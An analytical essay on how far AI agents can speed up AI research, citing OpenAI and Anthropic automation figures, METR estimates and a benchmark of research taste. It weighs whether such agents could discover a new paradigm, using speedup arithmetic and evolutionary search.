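In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

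OpenAI says this future researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). A system could do that well by improving transformers, so OpenAI could meet its target without building anything able to find a new paradigm.

### Doing research and having ideas

The ability to carry out a project that somebody has already defined, by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results, is easily confused with the ability to come up with the concept behind it or to see that everyone is asking the wrong question. A research assistant told in 2016 to improve a translation system based on LSTMs could have spent years adjusting its settings. The larger gain came from people who asked whether the system needed the recurrent part at all.

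There is now a good deal of evidence about the first ability. In November OpenAI published a second post also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives its main results. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would affect these figures.

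The agents are also uneven, and have not yet mastered even the execution of research. They succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 35 per cent of assignments to launch one and 25 per cent of assignments to write code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, therefore describes them as shaky at core software engineering.

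Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks measured ran without supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate them.

METR provides a more independent estimate. According to Infobae, citing The Defiant, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing work inside Anthropic and concluded that the company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions are additive, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

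This is strong evidence that AI speeds up research within the current paradigm, but weak evidence that it could find a new one, because a company can improve its models quickly through a long series of conventional changes. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and suggest that governments revise any long timelines if systems substantially automate more than half of it. Anthropic's 26 per cent does not measure quite the same thing, so it does not show that AI is halfway to that threshold.

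Kirgis and colleagues looked more directly at open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the projects. Two projects are a very small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, but the results fit what researchers at OpenAI say about their own agents.

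OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the central ideas in two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

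These are recollections, and people are not very reliable at remembering who first thought of something in a conversation. They may also prefer to credit themselves. But the change between September and November is notable because it concerns the ability that matters most here. Even so, the ideas went into another GPT model, so they are evidence that AI can help the existing paradigm evolve. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as comparable to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which would again help mostly with execution.

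Researchers at OpenAI complain that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas deserve attention. One of them, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), thinks he is still the better judge but is not at all sure this will last. Anthropic has tried to measure taste in AI safety research with a benchmark called TASTE. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that newer models score worse on it once a shortcut is removed, and some fall below chance.

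A model with no taste should score at about chance, so the answers of a model that scores below chance must differ systematically from the answer key. Zvi suggests that the model may have a different philosophy of research. This is a general problem with testing for taste, because the answer key reflects what experts think now, and a new paradigm usually begins with an idea that most experts consider unpromising.

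### If AI lacks what it would have to find

If Deutsch is right that present AI systems cannot create new explanations, then they cannot find the theory that would make them creative, because a theory of creativity would itself be a new explanation. People would have to find it first. Conversely, if a language model did work out such a theory unaided, it would already have had the ability that the theory was supposed to supply.

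The objection is valid, but its strength depends on which ability present systems lack. It applies fully if the missing ability is creativity, as Deutsch thinks. It is much weaker if systems lack a model of the physical world, as LeCun thinks, or a way of learning from experience, as Sutton thinks. A program can help to design something that has an ability the program lacks, as software for designing aircraft does. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights might invent a way of changing weights safely.

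Byrnes's view falls between these. He thinks fixed weights prevent a system from building one new concept on another over a long period. A language model might find a new learning algorithm if that requires only a clever combination of known ideas. But if it requires a new field, with concepts that take years to develop, Byrnes would expect the model to fail because of its fixed weights, the same limitation that makes a new algorithm necessary.

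Even Deutsch's version of the objection leaves room for AI as an assistant. People could supply the ideas while agents tested them. How much this would help depends on where the time goes. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Suppose testing takes 80 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then goes about 3.6 times faster, and even instant tests would make it only five times faster. But if people spend 95 per cent of the time waiting for someone to have the right idea, the same improvement in testing speeds up the project by only about 5 per cent. Any reason to think that AGI needs a missing concept is also a reason to think that most of the time goes on finding the idea.

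The true gain is probably larger than the formula gives, though nobody knows by how much. In the formula, thinking and testing are separate, but researchers often get ideas from unexpected results, so more experiments should produce more ideas. Agents also make it easy to try ideas that a busy person would have dismissed.

### Searching as evolution did

Another reply is that the search may not require concepts, since evolution produced intelligence without them. A laboratory could have AI agents make millions of small changes to learning algorithms, test each one and build on the best.

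There is some evidence that this can work. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers. The search started from empty programs and arrived at small neural networks that learned by adjusting their weights to reduce their errors, though nobody had built neural networks into it. But the researchers had chosen the tasks and the overall structure of the programs, and the search rediscovered a method that people already knew.

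The cost of finding a new paradigm depends on how often experiments succeed. If one in a million succeeds, running a million gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. At $100 each, they would cost $100 million, about a tenth of what AMI Labs raised. If one in a billion succeeds, reaching the same chance would cost $100 billion.

It also matters whether partial progress shows up in the results. Suppose a new method needs ten changes, and finding each takes 100 attempts on average. If every change brings a visible improvement, the search can find them one after another in about 1,000 attempts. If the changes help only when all ten are present, the search needs about 100^10, or 10^20, attempts, which is more than anyone could run. Someone with a theory of which changes belong together could skip most of these attempts.

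Evolution's success suggests that intelligence can be reached gradually, without ten lucky changes at once. Each of our ancestors had a brain that worked well enough for it to survive and reproduce, so brains must have developed through a series of workable designs. This doesn't show that researchers could follow such a route, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and tested designs on whole animals in the real world.

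Small experiments can also mislead. A search that judged ideas by small experiments alone might have ranked the transformer among many minor improvements, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. For continual learning, a convincing test may have to run for weeks or months. A laboratory can run many such tests at the same time, but it can't make each one much shorter without changing what the test measures.

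However, a thorough search may be able to find some changes that later look like new concepts, such as the transformer. An agent that systematically deleted components from existing translation systems might have tried removing the recurrent part, although it would also have had to find a new way to represent word order. Such a search probably couldn't find a theory of creativity of the kind Deutsch has in mind, because nobody knows what to vary or how to score the results.

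Whether AI agents help find a new paradigm depends largely on who directs them. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work on language models, because that is what the researchers there are building, so more automation at those companies would not necessarily mean more work on alternatives. But neolabs can use agents too. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Giving 20 researchers that much every day for a year would cost about $17.5 million, less than 2 per cent of what AMI Labs has raised.
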